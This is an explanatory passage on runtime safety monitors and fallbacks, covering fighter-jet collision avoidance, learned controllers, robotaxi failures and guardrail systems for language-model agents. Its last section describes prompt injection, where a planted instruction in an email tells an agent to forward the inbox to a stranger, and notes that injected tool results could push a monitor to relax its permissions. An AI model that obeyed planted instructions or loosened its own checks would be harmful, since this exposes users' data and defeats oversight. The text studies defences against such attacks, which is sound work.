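The flight tests also followed a conservative starting rule. The team simulated every run first, then flew the initial runs with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. For selected runs, it reduced this time to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. If the control room called an abort, the pilot could trigger the recovery manually.

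### Why preventing collisions came last

Skoog lists three requirements in order of priority. The system must do no harm, it must not impede the pilot, and it must prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because each requirement limits how the system may pursue the ones below it.

To do no harm, the system may take over only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. If a faulty sensor showed an inverted aircraft as upright, for example, pulling up hard would send the aircraft towards the ground. The system therefore monitors its own data and equipment for errors.

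The system must not impede the pilot, so it must avoid nuisance activations, in which it takes control although the pilot is in no danger. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering. An unexpected pull can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives preventing nuisance warnings priority over recovering the aircraft.

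Suppose a system prevents 98 per cent of ground collisions when it is on, but false alarms lead pilots to turn it off on one flight in ten. If the danger is the same on every flight, it prevents only about 88 per cent overall. A less sensitive system that prevents 95 per cent and that pilots leave on would save more of them.

Switching at the last moment avoids most nuisance activations, because a pilot who is deliberately flying low will normally have pulled up already. But it leaves less room for error. In the 30-degree dive from the table, the aircraft descends 125 metres per second, so if the map shows the ground 50 metres too low, the error reduces the margin by 0.4 seconds.

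These priorities suit human pilots, who usually know what they are doing. When Auto GCAS lacks reliable information, it leaves the pilot in control, whereas the cautious shields in the earlier cases blocked actions whose risk was uncertain. A new learned controller has no comparable record to justify trusting it in the same way. Unnecessary interventions would still interrupt its task, but they wouldn't lead it to turn the monitor off, as an annoyed pilot might.

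### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is undated, so the total may now be higher. Counting each case means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is more credible because the system takes over late.

The laboratory also states that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. The number of aircraft saved isn't enough to confirm the 98 per cent figure without the number of such crashes in aircraft fitted with the system.

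The system reached the F-35 in 2019. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Adding a backup to an older aircraft can be difficult. In January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16 that lacked Auto GCAS during a night mission, after the pilot reported a computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. Whether Auto GCAS would have saved him is unknown. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers must change the wiring and structure and add a special flight computer to install the system. Reports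 from Taiwan suggest that this work will continue until 2028.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 whose flight systems can imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first let machine-learning software fly it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Officials have not disclosed who won. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

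The software had practised in billions of simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that these simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the live flights. DefenseScoop quotes the Defense Department as saying that the team also trained and tested the software to stay within the flight envelope, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow combat training rules. These rules included where the software could use weapons and when it had a clear line of fire.

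The department's statement describes this work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", so the team had no proof that the software would comply. Officials emphasise the safety pilots on board as the outside protection. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the pilots could disengage the software independently but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots had not needed to take over in the earlier flights either.

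As with the quadrotor, so few flights are weak evidence about rare failures. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

A safety pilot may also be too slow. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. The aircraft would then still have to turn away. At close range, the planned separation and the gradual build-up probably protected the crews more than the disengage switch did.

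*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a proposed flight test that is closer to Simplex. A neural network would fly one of two aircraft in formation, and an automatic monitor would prevent collisions. A safety pilot would watch and could take over at any time. The aircraft would stay far enough apart to recover if a test crossed a safety boundary.

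Testing has since expanded. In May 2024, Kendall flew in the AI-controlled aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). That September, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a filter on the X-62A that gradually blends in a backup's commands instead of switching to them all at once, though a human pilot was flying (2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*).

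In April 2026, the Air Force tested software that used a live infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. These rules sound much like a shield, but Kohler doesn't describe how they work or how often they intervened.

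In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary fleet F-16 fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control, and so serves as both the monitor and the backup.

### Returning control and retraining

A pilot can turn the AI back on once the danger has passed. In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stays off until someone re-enables it, just as staff had to switch BCOOLER back on. The Neural Simplex Architecture, developed by Phan and colleagues, automates this step and retrains the neural network while the backup is in control.

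If their monitor returned control too early, the rover would keep switching back and forth between controllers. The monitor therefore waits until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which is far enough for several more steps at top speed before another switch could be necessary. Braking alone would not create that distance, so after stopping, the backup picks a safe direction at random and drives the rover away from the obstacle.

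Meanwhile, the network keeps proposing commands that the rover doesn't carry out. A program simulates where each command would have led, and the network learns from the result. A command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region earns −20,000 points, and one that would have brought it to the target earns 10,000.

The researchers ran the system from 10,000 random starting positions. The monitor switched to the backup in 456 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the network, without the backup, from 1,000 starting positions at different stages of retraining.

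| Retraining updates | Proposed an unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another 3 million samples of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the network handled badly. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't show how much retraining would help on a new course.

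The network has to learn from its own rejected commands. In a separate experiment with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced unrecoverable commands during training and recorded only the replacements. After training, these networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, while networks trained with a penalty for their own unrecoverable commands never did. This held for both an on-policy algorithm and DDPG, which is off-policy. The DDPG result casts doubt on the advice in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that off-policy algorithms can safely learn from the executed action alone.

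The researchers also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup can only turn the pump off, and it can't remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor has to stop an excessive dose before delivery. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which left it more room to improve than a better starting network would have had. The monitor switched to the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In 1,000 test runs without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained network never did.

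Retraining doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the guarantee depends only on the monitor and the backup. But both rely on a model of the system, and Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real system to future work. If the rover's brakes delivered only half the expected deceleration, it would need 0.4 metres to stop from top speed. The monitor could still let the rover get within 0.41 metres of an obstacle before switching to the backup, and the rover would stop about 1 centimetre from the obstacle instead of the required 20.

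## Driverless cars: three built-in precautions and how they failed

A car has a simpler fallback than an aircraft because it can stop. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request help from remote staff when they can't handle a situation. This only works if the car stops in time, stays stopped and doesn't block anyone who urgently needs to pass. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to brake in time, in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi stopped but then moved off again, and in 2025 stationary Waymo robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco. In all three cases, precautions the company had built in contributed to the failure.

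### Uber: a pause to rule out false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The timeline of the crash below comes from the car's own data, as given in the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

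| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
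| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert and plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The system detected the pedestrian early but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving sideways. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

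When the system finally detected the emergency, it took no action for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over.

An emergency meant any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car could still avoid the collision within these limits after the pause, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

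The pause may have mattered less than these limits. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, judging by the recorded speeds. Police tests put the Volvo's full braking on that road at about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop it in about 21 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At Uber's limit of 7, the car would have needed 27 metres to stop and would have hit her at a little under 20 miles per hour. The limit on how quickly braking could increase would have raised the impact speed to between 30 and 35, so removing the pause alone would have reduced it only slightly from the actual 39.

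Designers of aircraft systems also delay intervention to avoid nuisance activations, but in an aircraft a pilot is actively flying. Uber's operator was only supervising, and the system didn't alert her when the pause began. She looked down towards her phone from six seconds until about one second before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could have served as an independent backup, as in the Simplex architecture. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

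Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. In many of these cases the car didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, and the system was designed to detect pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 miles per hour, about as fast as the car was going.

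The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. To reduce false alarms, Uber had weakened a precaution and relied on the operator to compensate, without adequate measures to keep the operator attentive. After the crash, the company made Volvo's braking available during automated driving. It also changed its own system to keep the tracking history after reclassifying an object, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a crash.

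Engineers wrote the pause, the braking limits and the rule for discarding an object's history. The report describes classification as combining data from lidar, radar and cameras, but doesn't specify whether a learned model did this. Either way, the system recognized the hazard late, and the engineers' rules then prevented almost any response.

### Cruise: a fallback that misread the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet (6 metres).

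Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found no faults in the hardware or software. The car had followed its collision procedure, which ranked collisions by how likely they were to have injured someone and set the response accordingly. After a serious frontal collision, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less serious side collision, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there, out of the traffic.

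The system inferred the point of impact from the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact. By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The system therefore classified the collision as a side impact and selected pulling over as the response.

A second error, in the map, was also necessary. The map had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place, so the car, which was already in that lane, set off to find an acceptable spot. With a correct map, it would presumably have had no reason to move.

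Once the car was moving, its sensors picked up more signs that something was wrong. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and didn't track them. A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. The resulting mismatch between wheel speeds triggered a different safety procedure, which stopped the car 8.8 seconds after it hit her. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without that procedure.

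The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. The Cruise car was probably safer before its fallback manoeuvre than during it.

A stricter design, like Carr and colleagues' grid-world shields, would have allowed only actions that were safe in every state the car could be in. Moments before the impact, the Cruise car had lost track of a pedestrian directly ahead. She could therefore have been under its wheels, so this rule would have required the car to stay where it was.

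Koopman similarly argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It doubts that a reasonable human driver could have done so. Koopman agrees about the timing but puts more weight on the car's earlier behavior, because it had accelerated while the pedestrian was crossing its lane and didn't treat her stopping in front of the Nissan as a warning.

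The record is clearer than in Uber's case about which parts were learned. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move, and this model contributed to the decision to keep accelerating. The severity ranking and the choice of stopping manoeuvre were written rules, which could have worked as intended if the information about the collision had been correct. The published report redacts most of the description of perception, so outsiders can't tell whether a learned component caused the system to lose track of the pedestrian.

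California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise eventually stopped operating robotaxis altogether.

### Waymo: waiting for permission at dark traffic lights

Requiring a person's approval before the car moved could have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash. Waymo used a similar precaution at traffic lights that had lost power. During a large power cut on 20 December 2025, that precaution left its robotaxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco.

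The power cut began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Three days later, Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* explained that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. But sometimes a car first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo adds that the car waits until someone answers, which usually happens promptly.

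The arrangement worked for much of the day. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and 829 cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that the cars had coped well at first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that as the blackout continued into the evening, the cars encountered more dark signals and sent more requests, until the staff could no longer keep up.

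At 4 p.m. Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit (2026), but then had to clear the cars still on the streets.

Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. That is almost two for every car in the area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

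People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, a delay that can cost a life, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had spoken of a "small number of instances" at a state hearing in January.

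Waymo describes the four-way-stop rule and the confirmation requests as deliberate design choices. It doesn't explain which parts of its driving system are learned, or whether a learned estimate of uncertainty triggers those requests. The second point matters because such an estimate might rise in many cars at once during an unfamiliar blackout.

### A safe default for one car and a traffic jam for a fleet

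When a single car waits two minutes at a dark intersection, other drivers can usually go around it. On ordinary days, cars also run into trouble at different times, so a small team can help them all. But a blackout can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

A simple calculation shows how suddenly such a system can fail. The figures are invented, because Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote staff it has for each car. Suppose 20 people each need one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Suppose also that each moving car meets many dark signals and asks for confirmation once every 25 minutes on average.

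With 400 cars, about 16 requests arrive each minute, and most cars get an answer almost immediately. If 800 cars all kept moving, they would send 32 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 20. Stopped cars therefore accumulate until only 500 are still moving, which is few enough for the staff to keep up. The other 300 are stationary, and each waits about 15 minutes.

In general, if $N$ is the number of cars, $\lambda$ the number of requests per minute from each moving car and $\mu$ the number of answers the staff can give per minute, then an overloaded system settles at about

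$$N - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}$$

stopped cars. The table shows how this changes with each quantity.

| Invented scenario | Cars | Answers per minute | Time between a moving car's requests | Cars stopped | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleet | 400 | 20 | 25 min | About 16 | About 1 min |
| Large fleet | 800 | 20 | 25 min | 300 | 15 min |
| Large fleet, slower answers | 800 | 10 | 25 min | 550 | 55 min |
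| Large fleet, fewer requests | 800 | 20 | 50 min | About 16 | About 1 min |

Doubling the fleet increases the number of stopped cars almost twentyfold. The third row shows how a jam can make itself worse. A blocked intersection is harder to assess through a car's cameras than a clear one, and if each answer takes twice as long, most of the fleet stops.

The real jam was probably more complicated. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car with permission to go might still be stuck behind one without it, so the staff would have to answer requests in the right order. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning these requests are inadequate, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

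He also suggests, as speculation, that the power cut may have interrupted the wireless connection between the cars and the staff, or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks did fail in the outage. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation and hasn't published data showing how much each problem contributed.

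In every version, waiting counted as safe. But a robotaxi waiting at an intersection, unlike Könighofer and colleagues' robot in its corridor, is part of the traffic and can delay an ambulance behind it. A rule based only on the risk of crossing leaves out that delay. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't has not clearly reached one.

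### A starting rule that outlived its scale

Waymo writes that it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", which makes them a conservative starting rule. While Waymo had few cars on the road and little experience with dark signals, having a person check a car's decision took little effort and could prevent a serious mistake.

The company adds that the approach had worked in smaller outages. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that it had more than 2,500 cars in several metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. It was hard to predict from small outages what would happen in a large one. In the illustration, a fleet of 400 cars has almost no delays, so someone looking at its records would have to calculate the load to see that 800 cars would bring the system to a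 halt.

For the quadrotor and the cooling plants, the decision to relax a starting rule depended on whether the system had proved safe enough. Waymo also had to consider how many cars its rule could support. That limit depended on the number of remote staff, so the rule became riskier as the fleet grew, even if each car drove better than before.

This supports Koopman's view, reported by Fortune, that the cars' software doesn't appear to have failed and that the outage exposed an "operational management failure". Waymo could have kept the rule and still avoided much of the jam by hiring enough staff for a citywide outage or withdrawing cars as requests piled up. In the illustration, taking 400 of the 800 cars off the road would have prevented the backlog, provided they left before getting stuck.

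### What Waymo changed

Waymo decided to reduce the number of requests. It announced in its blog post that it was giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At a city hearing in March 2026, Jain said that the company could now send instructions to the whole fleet during an outage, and that the cars then wouldn't need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

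There is a good argument for this change. A single dark signal may mean that the light is broken or that the car has failed to see it properly. If Waymo already knows that the power is out across the district, a mistake by the car is much less likely, so a person's confirmation adds less.

The confirmations' contribution to safety is harder to judge. Waymo hasn't published how often its staff told a car not to go, or how many of the 7,000 crossings took place without a check. Even if none of the crossings ended in a collision and all were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as about one in 2,300, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, another outage with 7,000 crossings would lead to about three collisions. The actual rate is probably far lower, since the cars had experience with dark signals before December, but one day's record can't establish that.

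The new arrangement also depends on someone at Waymo recognising the outage and on the instruction reaching the cars. If mobile networks fail along with the traffic lights, a car may receive neither the instruction nor an answer to its request. Waymo hasn't publicly explained what the car would do then.

According to SFCTA, Waymo also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. The hotline had been another bottleneck. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of documents obtained by the magazine Fast Company, reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the outage and spent almost three hours on the phone with it.

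At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and agreed with the city that first responders shouldn't have to move its cars. But it declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity. Without these figures, the city can't do the calculation above with real numbers.

In the Cyprus Mail article, Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. An earthquake would be a harder test than the December outage because it could damage roads and mobile networks as well as the power supply. Robotaxis would then have many reasons to ask for help besides dark intersections.

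The fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo, and a different problem has caused another jam. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Better handling of dark signals would not have prevented this. Limiting how many cars may be in one area would help with both problems, because fewer could then fail together, whatever the cause.

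San Francisco already applies a limit of this kind at large events, using geofences, which are virtual boundaries that robotaxis are not supposed to cross. A car doesn't have to recognise that it is in difficulty for a geofence to work, but it does have to receive the boundary and obey it. A deputy fire chief told the hearing that during the December outage, a Waymo car entered an area it was meant to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave the emergency to deal with it.

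## Language-model agents: written rules checked before each action

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act by calling tools, which are functions such as "send an email", "run this code" or "transfer money". The program carries out each call and adds the result to the model's input.

A language-model agent is a learned controller. Its observations are the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls, its actions are new tool calls, and the model is its policy. The policy is unpredictable, because the same request can lead to different calls on different runs. But the agent can affect the outside world only through these calls, each of which has a name and a fixed list of arguments, so they are an obvious place to put a check.

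### The parts of a rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. The table shows two of the paper's examples.

| Part | Payment assistant | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to transfer money | The robot is about to pour something |
| Condition | The recipient is not a verified family member | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet |
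| Enforcement | Ask the user | Stop |

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send $100 to Bob. The user means their son, who regularly receives money, but a new colleague may have the same name. The model produces a transfer call, and AgentSpec intercepts it before it reaches the bank. The call matches the trigger, so AgentSpec evaluates the condition, a Python function that checks the recipient. If the recipient is the son, the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise the agent pauses, and the user approves or cancels the payment.

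A rule can also substitute a preset action or prompt the language model to reconsider. Reconsidering is the weakest of these options because it returns the decision to the model whose choice the rule just rejected.

AgentSpec works as a post-shield with a separate fallback for each rule. It lets through any call that triggers no rule, so it protects only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

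### Tests on code, household tasks and driving

Wang and colleagues tested the code agent on a benchmark of 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run code in 422 cases. The hand-written rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. Wang and colleagues claim more than 90 per cent, but that requires leaving out two categories, which raises the figure to 91 per cent. In those two, the agent ran code that did not contain the flaw it had been asked to produce, so the rules had no flaw to detect.

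People then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. This benchmark can't measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary programming, which could be quite different.

The household robot received dangerous instructions such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. AgentSpec lets it find the mug, fill it, pick it up and find the laptop, because none of these steps triggers the pouring rule, but stops it when it tries to pour the water. That rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks.

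Without rules, the robot carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the category. With 12 rules, it carried out none. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

The driving test used Apollo, self-driving software that isn't a language model. The rules mostly adjust its planner. For example, when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, one rule sets the following distance to 10 metres and the overtaking distance to 20 metres. The car had previously broken a traffic law or become stuck in eight scenarios. With six such rules, it obeyed the law in every run of those scenarios.

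The checks take very little time. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the code agent, which ran for 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, which ran for 9.82 seconds. Wang and colleagues' figures for the checks exclude the time spent asking a person or a language model, which is much longer.

### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o1 model to write them. They gave o1 no examples of risky cases for driving. For code and household tasks, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

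| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flagged 79% of attempted runs (91% without the two categories) | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot | Blocked every dangerous task | Blocked 95.56% of risky cases |
| Driving | Lawful in 8 of 8 scenarios | Lawful in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The household figure is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 95.56 per cent as both the share of risky cases blocked and the precision, which is the share of blocked cases that were risky. They also report a recall of 70.96 per cent, and recall normally means the share of risky cases caught. The rules may therefore have missed anywhere from about 4 to 29 per cent of risky cases.

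Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples and ignored similar ones. Others were too broad. Asked to prevent harmful pouring, o1 banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. o1's collision rule made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the human-written rule had it slow down, follow or overtake. A person reviewing such rules can easily spot a ban on pouring but would find it much harder to notice a file missing from a list.

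### Progent: starting with the fewest permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses AgentSpec's default and blocks every call that no rule allows. It follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its current task requires.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's latest to-do email. The first policy allows only searching for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read emails, look up the account name and post a message. Once the lookup returns the name, a new policy limits posting to that account. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey it, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.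 The agent then goes on to post the summary.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in. Those results may contain planted instructions, so a separate program, a logic solver, compares each proposal with the current policy. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

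Any proposal that would allow a new call needs approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the language model proposes. In one set of tests, 6 per cent of the updates needed approval.

Progent's initial permissions are a conservative starting rule, but they expand because the task turns out to require more, possibly within seconds, whereas the quadrotor's safe range expanded because earlier flights had gone well. The agent has no record of using the new permission safely, so whoever approves it has to judge from the request alone.

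Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant harmful instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, chat and office tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. They report that task completion held up on both.

In the main tests, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee doesn't explain these results. They came mostly from the language model's policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

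*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that planted text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its limits. The 2026 paper also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and don't cover what an agent writes in its replies. The solver addresses the first problem only if someone is prepared to refuse an expansion of permissions, and Shi and colleagues accept that users can make mistakes in that decision. They also exclude harm that uses only the permissions a task needs, such as steering an agent towards one seller's product when the user has asked it to shop.

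### ShieldAgent: rules taken from policy documents

Companies often have their rules in writing already, though not in a form that a program can check. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use a language model to extract policies from documents such as the handbook of GitLab, a software company, and translate them into temporal logic. One GitLab policy forbids unauthorised handling of confidential information. A rule derived from it reads

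$$(\text{confidential} \wedge \neg\,\text{authorised}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{delete},$$

where $\neg$ means "not". The program then splits vague rules into ones it can check, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the actions they govern. Human experts may correct the result.

Before an agent deletes data, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deletion. It searches the agent's history and uses other models to decide whether the data are confidential and whether the user has authorised the deletion. It then compares the probability it assigns to taking the action with the probability it assigns to leaving it out. Each probability is proportional to

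$$\exp\Big(\sum_r \theta_r\Big),$$

where the sum covers the rules that hold in that case and $\theta_r$ is the weight of rule $r$. ShieldAgent permits the action if its probability minus that of leaving it out is at least a chosen threshold.

Suppose the rule above has a weight of 2 and is the only one that applies, and the threshold is −0.1. An unauthorised deletion gets a probability of 0.12, against 0.88 for not deleting, so ShieldAgent blocks it. If the weight were only 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.475 and 0.525, and ShieldAgent would allow the deletion although it breaks the rule. Chen and colleagues learn the weights from labelled examples because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and strictly enforcing them all would cause many false alarms. As a result, ShieldAgent cannot guarantee that any particular rule will hold.

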